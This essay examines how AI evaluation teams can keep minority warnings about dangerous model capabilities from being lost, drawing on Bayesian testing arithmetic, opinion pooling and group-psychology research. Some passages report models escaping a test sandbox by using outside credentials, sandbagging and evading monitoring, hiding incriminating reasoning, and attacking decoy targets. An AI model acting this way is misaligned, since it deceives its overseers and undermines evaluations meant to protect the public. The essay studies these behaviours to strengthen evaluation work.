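# Keeping minority warnings about dangerous AI capabilities alive in evaluation teams

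## What does it mean to keep a minority warning alive?

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The scores are rarely conclusive, so a team of evaluators has to debate what they mean and then tell the company's leaders whether the model has the ability. Sometimes most of the team thinks it does not, while one or two members think it might. Those members hold a minority hypothesis, which is an explanation or forecast that most of a team thinks unlikely but at least one member thinks worth testing.

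A team can mishandle a minority warning by losing it before anyone has tested it, or by acting on it only because the person raising it is senior or insistent. US intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem since 1950, when they began writing joint estimates of what foreign states can and will do.

### From a threat to a signature

A capability evaluation is a set of tests and judgements meant to establish what an AI model can do. It starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause what harm with the model's help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, would have developers state the type of actor, the route to misuse and the abilities that make it possible. This replaces a general fear about terrorism with a specific question, such as whether the model could help a person with basic laboratory training misuse a known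 pathogen.

The company then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said in advance it will add safeguards or take other action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger the company tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it remains a full public account of the steps.

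Evaluators then test stand-ins for the dangerous task, because nobody will have a novice make a real weapon. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks a test into the ability being tested, the task, the exact system and its settings, the inputs, the criteria for a good answer, the metric and the analysis. A colleague might have chosen any of these differently. OpenAI sets a warning score before running its automated tests, and backs them with slower "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

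A score also depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, further training or more attempts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists full elicitation among the commitments developers share. OpenAI uses the strongest settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best software it has for letting the model use tools. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better elicitation method.

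People then use their judgement to interpret the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the threshold decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. A rule-out is a finding that a model does not have a given capability. In notes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its published rules for managing severe risks, Anthropic wrote that the rule-out for one threshold for its model Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

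Outsiders can read the same results differently. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its newest model fell short of a biology threshold but rejected its conclusion about automated AI research. He based his objection on METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability, so the disagreement is partly about how well evidence about one model applies to another.

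Finally, someone writes a report and someone signs a decision. At OpenAI the report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

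A National Intelligence Estimate, the US government's most authoritative written judgement on a foreign question, goes through a comparable series of steps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, officials first circulate terms of reference that define the main issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies negotiate over it, sometimes at length, before the agency heads consider the final text. The result is a coordinated estimate, meaning a judgement agreed among several agencies, with disagreements noted in the text. Kent (1975), who had run the office that produced these estimates, gave formal dissent its own heading in an account of how they were made. OpenAI's framework provides for documenting the advisory group's decision and reasoning, but has no matching provision for recording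 a member's disagreement.

### Where a lone judgement drops out

A minority warning can be lost before anyone runs a test. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* explains that the terms of reference define an estimate's key questions. A threat model does the same in an AI evaluation. Suppose a team asks whether a model can carry out an attack alone. One member thinks it can't, but that it could if a skilled person stepped in twice. That member's honest answer is "no", so the worrying part of their view never comes up.

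Averaging can remove a judgement even when the team asked for it. If nine evaluators say there is a 2% chance that a model has some ability and a tenth says 60%, the mean is 7.8% and the median is 2%. Averages often make good forecasts, but a report with either figure alone doesn't show that the evaluators disagreed. Ten people who all believed 7.8% would have produced the same mean. If the tenth evaluator has watched the model complete the hardest step, leaders need to know what probability the other nine would give after seeing it too.

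Drafting can also obscure a minority warning, because people who disagree about a sentence look for wording they can all accept. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but fell short of the threshold for novel ones. It held this view "with some uncertainty". The phrase is candid and appears in the executive summary, where leaders will see it, but it would fit both a team whose members all put the chance that the model meets the threshold at 15% and a team with one member at 70% and the rest near zero. The first team might want more testing in general, while the second should probably run whatever test the dissenter has in mind.

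The last place a warning can be lost is the summary. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) puts the executive summary of findings on page 9 and a limitation headed "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe" nearly sixty pages later. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that limitation. But a busy reader may stop after the summary, so whether the doubt affects a decision depends on whoever chooses what to carry into the summary.

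None of this requires anyone to suppress anything.

### A definition that an outsider could check

"Alive" needs a meaning that does not depend on how well the dissenter was treated or how strongly they feel. A minority hypothesis is alive if the team's records show all of the following:

- Someone has written it down as a claim about a particular model and level of ability, precise enough to be false.
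- Its holder has given it a probability, which stands beside the other members' figures.
- There is a test that could count for or against it. At least one possible result must be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
- One named person owns it, with the time and access to get the test run.
- The team has fixed a date for review or a reopening condition, meaning an event, agreed in advance, that sends a shelved hypothesis back to testing.

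In an invented case, a team concludes that a model cannot build working exploits for a hardened browser. One engineer thinks the model failed because of the team's tools, and puts the chance that it can build them at 30%, while everyone else says 3%. The engineer proposes four days of work with better tools on ten recent flaws. Everyone agrees that this test would have a three in four chance of revealing the ability if the model has it, and would find nothing if the model lacks it.

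One success would then settle the matter in the engineer's favour. If the model fails on all ten flaws, the engineer's probability should fall to (0.30 × 0.25) / (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70), or about 10%, and the others' to just under 1%. The team might then reasonably shelve the question until better tools arrive. The engineer would have lost the argument for now, but the team would have kept the hypothesis alive throughout.

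Some existing practices come close to this. OpenAI keeps a list of "Research Categories", abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. One is sandbagging, where a model performs differently under evaluation than it would in real use. The company has committed to developing threat models and tests for these abilities and to reviewing them periodically. This provides the written claim and part of a test, but the framework gives the entries no probabilities, named owners or fixed review dates. The later governance framework comes closest to including a reopening condition. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. But those conditions apply to the company's own conclusion, and a dissenter's conditions would appear only if the drafters included them.

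When a hypothesis is kept alive, its owner can expect a test or a written reason for refusing one, and a line in the document that decision-makers read. The owner does not get a veto, so the engineer in the example cannot stop a release. Even OpenAI's whole advisory group cannot do so, since leadership may decide without it and, under the company's framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". The owner must also name a result that would lower the probability they assign to the hypothesis. Otherwise they have not supplied a test, and by this definition the hypothesis is not alive, however firmly they hold it.

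### The two errors and who pays for them

A missed capability is a false negative, where evaluators conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. A false alarm occurs when they report an ability that the model lacks.

Most of the harm from a missed capability falls on people who had no part in the evaluation. OpenAI wrote its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The developer would also suffer from lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but its losses would be a small part of the total.

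A false alarm usually burdens the developer first, but it burdens users too. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted restricting its model Astra would also stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their own weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the safeguards on the general version of Anthropic's latest model block most biology research tasks, although Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks overall than with the previous version.

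These examples show the burdens of precaution in general, but they don't measure the burden of false alarms, because the developers had evidence that the abilities were real. When an alarm is false, the same precautions create the same burdens without protecting anyone. Some of these burdens fall on the public as well as AI companies, as when a flaw stays open or a medical study takes longer.

Developers sometimes accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) recounts that several companies did much the same in 2025, releasing models with stronger safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help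 to novices developing biological weapons. This rule also makes it easier to dissent, because a dissenter need only show a serious gap in the evidence that a model is below the threshold. But a determined critic can find some gap in almost any evaluation, so there is good reason to insist on a test.

### Can, would and should

"This model is dangerous" can mean that the model is able to do something harmful, that it would do it, or that the company ought to act. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes the first two as capabilities, which are what a system can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do. Harm is separate from both. *FUSE* (2026), a testing framework, treats dangerous capabilities only as a potential for harm, because actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what its user wants and which filters are in place.

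Evaluators also have to measure abilities and tendencies differently. More of an ability is better, since a stronger model should succeed on harder tasks, but a tendency such as risk aversion can be too strong or too weak for the task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that the field lacked a proper formal model for measuring tendencies, and extends the standard statistical model of test answers to supply one. The battery builds on that work by giving each task a lower and an upper bound, so a model can fail by showing too little or too much of the tendency.

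Ability and tendency can move in opposite directions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding software flaws. Anthropic also tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reported that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, it more often said it suspected it was being evaluated than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, so the 3.1% figure is weaker evidence than it first appears.

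OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) separates the three claims, about ability, tendency and action, unusually well. On ability, Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit-building. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. After experts also saw it break out of a hardened browser, the company concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. On tendency, OpenAI set out decoy targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. The previous model tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. On action, the company delayed parts of the work, strengthened its safeguards and restricted the most advanced cyber tools to a small group at first.

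A reasonable evaluator could accept the first finding and doubt the second. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could underperform on tests without detection, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If an evaluator suspects that the clean decoy result reflects caution under observation, more exploit-building tests will not help settle the question, because the suspicion is about what the model tends to do. Good behaviour by the model would not answer a worry about misuse either, since the harmful intention there comes from the user.

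An evaluator who writes only that a model "is not safe to release" has combined claims about the model's abilities and tendencies with a recommendation, and colleagues will struggle to find a result that could count against it. The evaluator can give each claim a probability and a test. The recommendation depends on those probabilities and on how much weight one gives to each kind of error, so leaders can reject it without disputing anything the evaluator believes about the model.

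## When is an unlikely danger worth further testing, and when should it be dropped?

Once a team has a probability for a worry about a model and a way to test for it, the team can calculate how reassured to be if the test finds nothing, and whether another test is worth running. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty lies in estimating its inputs and in recognizing when tests that look separate share a weakness.

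### What a failed test leaves behind

Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. The team's test detects the capability 60% of the time when it is present, and never gives a false positive. The team runs the test and finds nothing.

Imagine 1,000 models in this position. About 100 have the capability, and the test catches 60 of them. It finds nothing in the other 40, or in the 900 models that lack the capability. Of the 940 models with a clean result, then, 40 have the capability, which is about 4.3%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. If H is the hypothesis that the model has the capability and F is a failed test:

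P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / [P(F | H) × P(H) + P(F | not H) × P(not H)]

= (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.3%

Odds make repeated tests easier to follow. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and each independent failure multiplies the odds by 0.4. Three failures multiply the odds by 0.064, which lowers the probability to about 0.7%.

All of this depends on the 60% detection rate, and teams seldom know their real rate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests at the time were generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends measuring the rate with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even with a good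 control, if the new model underperforms on tasks that look like evaluations and the control model doesn't, the true rate is lower than the measured one.

The size of a test is a poor guide to its strength. Kaur gives the example of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 tries from one that does so once in 2,000. A clean result multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.77, which would lower the team's estimate from 10% to about 8%. Kaur compares this with a hypothetical attack by skilled testers that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack would lower the estimate from 10% to about 1.2%.

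### Three failures with one cause

Now suppose the team runs three tests that share a flaw, such as software that the model cannot use properly. If the model has the capability, there is a 40% chance that the flaw hides it in all three tests. Three failures are therefore as likely as one, so the probability that the model has the capability is still 4.3%.

Real tests usually fall between complete independence and complete dependence. If the team gives the two equal weight, the chance that a capable model fails all three tests is the average of 6.4% and 40%, or 23.2%. That leaves a probability of about 2.5% that the model has the capability.

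After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ships listened for the beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, later had to decide how much weight to give that failed search. They put each beacon's chance of surviving the crash at 80%, and the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 90%. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one within range. If the beacons survived or failed together, the chance was 72%. The analysts gave the second case three times the weight of the first, which produced an overall chance of 77%.

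The searchers for Air France Flight 447 still doubted the plane's beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both had failed. In 2011 they found the wreck after a week, in an area that the second map marked as likely and that ships listening for the beacons had thoroughly covered. Tests on a recovered beacon suggested that neither had ever worked. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that if the searchers had treated the area as already searched, they would not have found the plane.

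Aircraft had searched for floating debris for almost six days without finding any. This seemed so unlikely to Stone and colleagues that they allowed a 70% chance that the air search had been ineffective for reasons they did not know. An evaluation team could likewise allow some chance that a test does not work, even before anyone has found out why.

Results within a single test can also depend on each other. If a test's prompts come in families of 25 variations, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then by Kaur's formula 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial.

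### What another test is worth

Whether to keep testing also depends on the loss from a missed capability and the cost of another test. Suppose missing a capability would cause a loss of 1,000 units, another independent test costs 5, and finding the capability averts the whole loss. The expected saving from the test is the probability that the model has the capability, times the chance that the test reveals it if it is there, times the loss averted.

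After one failure, a second test would save about 26 units (0.043 × 0.6 × 1,000), well above the 5 units it requires. After two independent failures, the probability is 1.7% and a third test would save about 10 units. After three, the probability is 0.7% and a fourth test would save only about 4, so the team should stop. Testing breaks even at a probability of 5 / 600, or about 0.83%.

If the three failed tests shared a flaw, the probability is still 4.3%, but a fourth test with the same flaw is worth nothing, because it cannot find what the others missed. A test built differently, with the same 60% chance of success, is worth about 26. Having already tested three times may therefore be a good reason to refuse another test with the same flaw, but it doesn't justify refusing one built differently.

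These figures assume that the team can measure money, delay and harm on one scale, that the 5 units include staff time, that the test never raises a false alarm, and that detecting the danger prevents all the harm. If safeguards would prevent only half the harm, the saving at 4.3% falls to about 13 units and the break-even probability doubles to 1.7%. The third test, which had looked clearly worthwhile, would then be barely worth running.

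Deciding to stop testing is different from deciding to release the model. For release, Kaur derives that the odds of the model being dangerous should be no higher than the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from releasing a dangerous model. If a needless delay does 10 units of harm and a dangerous release does 1,000, the limit is 1 to 100. Three independent failures bring the odds down to about 1 to 141, which is below the limit, but three failures with a shared flaw leave them at about 1 to 23, which is above it.

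### One dissenter and several averages

Suppose the team has five members' estimates instead of a single probability. Four members put the chance of the capability at 2%, and the fifth puts it at 40%. The median is 2% and the mean is 9.6%. The team could also take the geometric mean of the odds by converting each estimate to odds, multiplying them, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability. That gives about 3.9%.

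The choice affects how long the team keeps looking. The table below uses the same costs and the same 60% test. In it, each member updates by Bayes' rule after every independent failure, and then the team recalculates the average.

| Figure the team acts on | Before testing | Failed tests before it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.9% | 2 |
| Mean | 9.6% | 4 |
| Dissenter's own estimate | 40% | 5 |

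Everyone, including the four sceptics, should want the first test. The team members disagree only about the next four tests, which would cost 20 units in total, compared with a possible loss of 1,000. Debating whether to run those four could easily cost more than running them.

Taking the mean of the members' probabilities makes sense if one of them may be right and nobody can tell which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for this reason. A commenter objected with a lottery example: nine people put the chance that a ticket wins at one in 100 million, a tenth says one in ten, and the mean is one in 100, which is far too high. Another commenter replied with a case that has the same numbers. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the sequence's length and say about one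 in 100 million. The tenth has looked the sequence up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. A formula that uses only the numbers can't distinguish an unfounded estimate from one based on evidence.

The geometric mean of odds is a better fit when all five members have seen the same evidence and weighed it carefully. If everyone agrees on the strength of a new result, the team gets the same answer whether it averages before or after updating. With the ordinary mean, the order matters. After one failure, updating the 9.6% mean gives 4.1%, while updating each member's estimate and then averaging gives 4.9%. However, an overconfident sceptic can greatly lower the geometric mean without offering any evidence. If the four sceptics said 0.01% instead of 2%, the geometric mean would fall from 3.9% to about 0.06%, while the ordinary mean would fall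 only from 9.6% to 8%.

The median protects against careless or extreme answers, but it ignores how extreme they are. The fifth member could say 99% and the median would still be 2%. Over many questions, using the median often works well. In a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than those of individuals. But the same forecasters did badly on AI. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match a top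 team of virologists at laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030, but the researchers found that existing models had already done so.

The most worried specialist is not necessarily right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory. Superforecasters' predictions were closer to the results than those of biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. Their estimates also moved closer together after they had seen both the trial and one another's forecasts.

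A team can also keep its view as a range instead of averaging its members' estimates. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) surveys this option among others and concludes that no single method suits every occasion. Here the range is 2% to 40%, which puts the expected saving from the first test between 12 and 240 units. Since even 12 is more than 5, the team can order the test without settling who is right.

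### Taking the highest result

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model an alternative to averaging opinions. Evaluators run many tests and take the highest level of danger that any of them reveals, so one test that reveals a danger outweighs any number that don't.

The model places danger on a single scale, and gives each point on the scale a detection rate, r, which describes how well the tests cover that level. It assumes that a test for a level above the model's true ability always fails, so there are no false positives. If the true level is y and the capability threshold is y*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing altogether is:

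P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y

If the detection rate stays at 0.5 per unit, a model five units above the threshold has an 8% chance of escaping notice (e^−2.5). If the rate drops to 0.1 beyond one unit above the threshold, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, that chance rises to about 41%. A team with excellent tests for current models may therefore be poorly equipped to notice when the next model crosses the threshold.

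The rule is attractive to a dissenter, but it relies heavily on tests not producing false positives. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A team that runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model will get at least one alarm 64% of the time, and adding tests can raise the highest result but never lower it. A single scale is also a crude way to describe a model that is strong in biology and weak at hacking. Bova and colleagues accept that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and that real evaluations rarely supply the detection rates the formula needs. The rule is better for finding gaps in testing than for calculating danger.

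They also describe a problem that no formula prevents. A team under deadline dismisses an early warning as a false positive, then puts its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, sometimes with new tests designed to do so. It would help to follow one of their policy suggestions and write down, before running new tests, what results to expect if the current estimate is right and what to expect if it is too low.

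### Objections to the arithmetic

Anyone can justify another test by attaching a small probability to a fear and assuming a large enough loss. If a dissenter raises the loss from 1,000 units to a million, the break-even probability falls from 0.83% to 0.00083%, and nobody can judge whether a hunch is above or below that. The team can best prevent this by fixing the loss in the threat model before the argument starts and using the same figure for every hypothesis about that kind of harm. The calculation also can't justify testing for a danger that no test could reveal, because the chance of detection is zero and so is the expected saving. If there are still more worthwhile tests than the staff can run, the team can rank them by expected saving per unit of cost. It can also check people's past estimates against the results. If someone gives each of fifty such hypotheses a 10% probability, about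 five should turn out to be true.

A more serious objection is that false alarms use up attention and trust, as they have at times in the history of intelligence. The example has so far assumed there are none. If the test gives a false positive 5% of the time, and each false alarm causes 100 units of loss through delays and unnecessary safeguards, the break-even probability roughly doubles, to about 1.7%. A positive result is also no longer conclusive. Starting from 4.3%, it raises the probability that the danger is real to only about 35%, so nearly two in three alarms would be false. A positive result on a second, independent test of the same quality would raise it to 86%. Confirming an alarm before asking leaders to act on it usually takes few resources compared with responding to a false one.

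False alarms make later tests less useful by eroding leaders' trust in warnings. If leaders have heard so many false alarms that they ignore half of the true ones, detection averts only half the loss it otherwise would, and every future test is worth half as much. Dissenters who want their warnings heard therefore have their own reasons to care about false positives.

Critics also say that the probabilities are invented, and that decimal places make guesses look like measurements. They have a point, but a decision often needs less precision than the calculation suggests. With these costs, anyone whose prior was above about 2.1% should want a second test after one failure. The team doesn't need to know whether its prior should have been 10% or 40%, only whether it should have been above 2.1%, though sometimes it can't tell even that.

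### Deciding without a probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool for AI risks because it mixes up randomness and ignorance. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. From those three faces, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Only one of the six faces is known to have a star, which Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6. Two are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of a star, meaning the share of faces the evidence has not ruled out, is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

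A team can ask each evaluator for three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the model has the capability, certainty that it lacks it, and ignorance. In Lohn's scheme, the probability that the model has the capability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Suppose one evaluator gives 0.043, 0.957 and 0, and another gives 0.002, 0.045 and 0.953. Both probabilities are 4.3%, but the first evaluator has nearly excluded the capability, while the second has hardly any evidence either way. A report that gave only the 4.3% would hide this difference, which matters for deciding what to do next because the second evaluator has much more to learn from a good test.

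The method is less useful for deciding whether to test. For the second evaluator, Belief is 0.2% and Plausibility is 95.5%, so the expected saving from a test could be anywhere from about 1 unit to 573. Lohn also concedes that different rules for combining experts' estimates can give different and sometimes paradoxical answers. In one of Lohn's examples, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain there won't be one, while the other is 20% and 80% certain. One rule gives a combined Plausibility of 4%, and another gives 32%.

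Some decision rules use no probabilities. Minimax regret, for instance, picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. If the team tests and the capability is absent, its regret is 5 units, but if it doesn't test and the capability is present, its regret is 595, so the rule favors testing. It would still favor testing after three or even fifty tests had found nothing, because its result doesn't depend on how likely the capability is. The rule can justify a first test when a team can't estimate that likelihood, but it needs to be combined with a fixed testing budget.

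### Evidence for a claim and evidence for a test

Scientists do not normally announce a finding because someone thinks it has a 4.3% chance of being true. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which excludes rumours and impressions even when they carry some information. These rules are slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, roughly eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. But a shared standard of evidence is valuable because it can persuade people despite their biases, their conflicts of interest and priors they will never agree on. The blog's author fears that if policymakers relaxed this standard, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules.

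According to the same post, such caution could be fatal with AI, because models change faster than researchers can study them. A randomised trial by METR suggested that early-2025 AI tools slightly slowed software developers down. When METR tried to study late-2025 tools, the design broke down because developers left the study or changed what they worked on to avoid having to do their normal tasks without AI.

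An evaluation team can apply each standard to a different decision. To report that a model has a capability, it should have evidence that would convince a colleague who started at 2%. To choose its next test, it should be free to use hunches, partial results and one member's experience, because a mistake there wastes 5 units and commits nobody to a public claim. If a team applies the strict standard to both decisions, it can truthfully say "There is no evidence that the model can do this" after a single failed test. It may then treat that as a reason to stop, even when another test would still save five times as many units as it uses.

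### A rule for dropping a hypothesis

A team can reasonably drop a minority hypothesis when every test still available to it would cost more than it is expected to save:

p × s × a × L < c

Here p is the current probability that the model has the capability, s is the chance that the test would reveal it, L is the loss, a is the share of L that detection would avert, and c is the cost of the test, including the expected cost of false alarms. The team should agree on L before it sees any results, and measure s on a positive control where it can. It should count failures that share a flaw as one failure.

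When members disagree about p, the mean of their updated estimates is the safer choice as long as the dissenter may know something the others don't. Once colleagues have seen the dissenter's evidence and taken it into account, the geometric mean of the odds is easier to defend. The median is best kept for cases where the team has reason to think an extreme estimate is a mistake.

In the example with a 10% prior, the rule ends testing after three independent failures. If the three tests shared a flaw, testing continues as long as someone can build a different test with the same chance of success for less than about 26 units. If nobody can, more testing is pointless for now, but the team has not ruled out the danger. It should report the remaining 4.3% probability as unresolved and let leaders decide whether the model needs extra safeguards.

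When a team drops a hypothesis, it should keep a record of the last probability and a condition for reopening it. The most obvious conditions are a more capable model or a better elicitation method, either of which would require a new estimate of p or s. A fall in the cost of testing can justify reopening the hypothesis even if those estimates stay the same. For example, at a probability of 0.7%, a fourth independent test is worth running once it costs less than about 4 units.

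## Why do groups lose a warning that one member holds, and does appointing a devil's advocate help?

A team can weigh a colleague's evidence only if the colleague brings it up and the others take it in. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how often this fails to happen, mostly by giving small groups of students a problem to which the experimenters know the answer. They have found several ways for a group to lose what one person knows. The person may never mention it, or may mention it to people who have already made up their minds. Under pressure, the person may say something they don't believe, or they may reasonably set their own evidence aside because everyone else seems to have found the opposite.

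A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for another. This explains much of the disagreement about devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against the prevailing view whatever they believe.

### Facts that only one person has

Suppose five evaluators have all seen the same four runs in which a model failed at a task, and each has also seen one successful run that the others have not. Each evaluator knows of four failures and one success, although the group has seen four failures and five successes. They will discover this only if everyone describes the successful run they saw. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

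In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had students read about three candidates for student president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points to each rival's four. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each student saw all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, though together the four students had all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the experimenters had warned that members might have different information.

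Discussion tended to strengthen the mistaken preference. In one version of the experiment, support for the inferior candidate, B, rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Across all versions, 25 groups began with three members favouring one candidate and the fourth favouring another, and none of these groups chose the fourth member's candidate. Seven groups did choose the better candidate, A, despite the hidden profile, but all seven happened to start with at least two members who preferred A.

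Groups lose a warning that one member holds partly because only that person can raise it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that four people know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one person knows. People also prefer to mention facts that support their own choice, so groups spend more time discussing popular options.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 such studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024). *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from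 the same analysis. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of unique facts that were mentioned at all, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on unique facts. Groups that share more may also be better in other ways, but the figures suggest that a dissenter should worry more about getting every relevant fact mentioned than about dominating the meeting.

Sharing all the facts is often not enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information and then a written discussion that contained all of it. The participants still hardly ever found the best answer, because they judged the new facts by whether they fitted the preference they had already formed. Knowing other people's preferences also makes success less likely. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment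 in which 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they didn't know their colleagues' preferences, and 28% when they did. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences and 7% if they started with preferences. These results are a good argument for collecting first estimates privately.

The groups studied by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, were paid for the right answer but chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. One difficulty was memory. Lightle and colleagues point out that if a person forgets something everybody read, a colleague can supply it, but nobody can do so if only that person read it. Evaluation teams have an advantage because they keep logs. Sharika and colleagues let participants take notes and told them to give every attribute equal weight, and 23 of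 their 44 groups found the right answer. Their experiment also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so the notes may not explain the result.

### Going along with the majority

Some people who know the right answer will still give a wrong one when the rest of their group does. In Asch (1955), *Opinions and Social Pressure*, a student sat among six to eight others and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging the lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the students in these groups gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group's wrong answer.

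Students went wrong on 3.6% of the rounds when they faced one opponent, 13.6% with two, 31.8% with three, and 31.2% with fifteen. Three colleagues who agree can therefore be as hard to contradict as a whole department. Asch interviewed the students who had yielded. Some had decided that they must be wrong, others suspected that the majority was wrong but followed it anyway, and a few had taken the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide.

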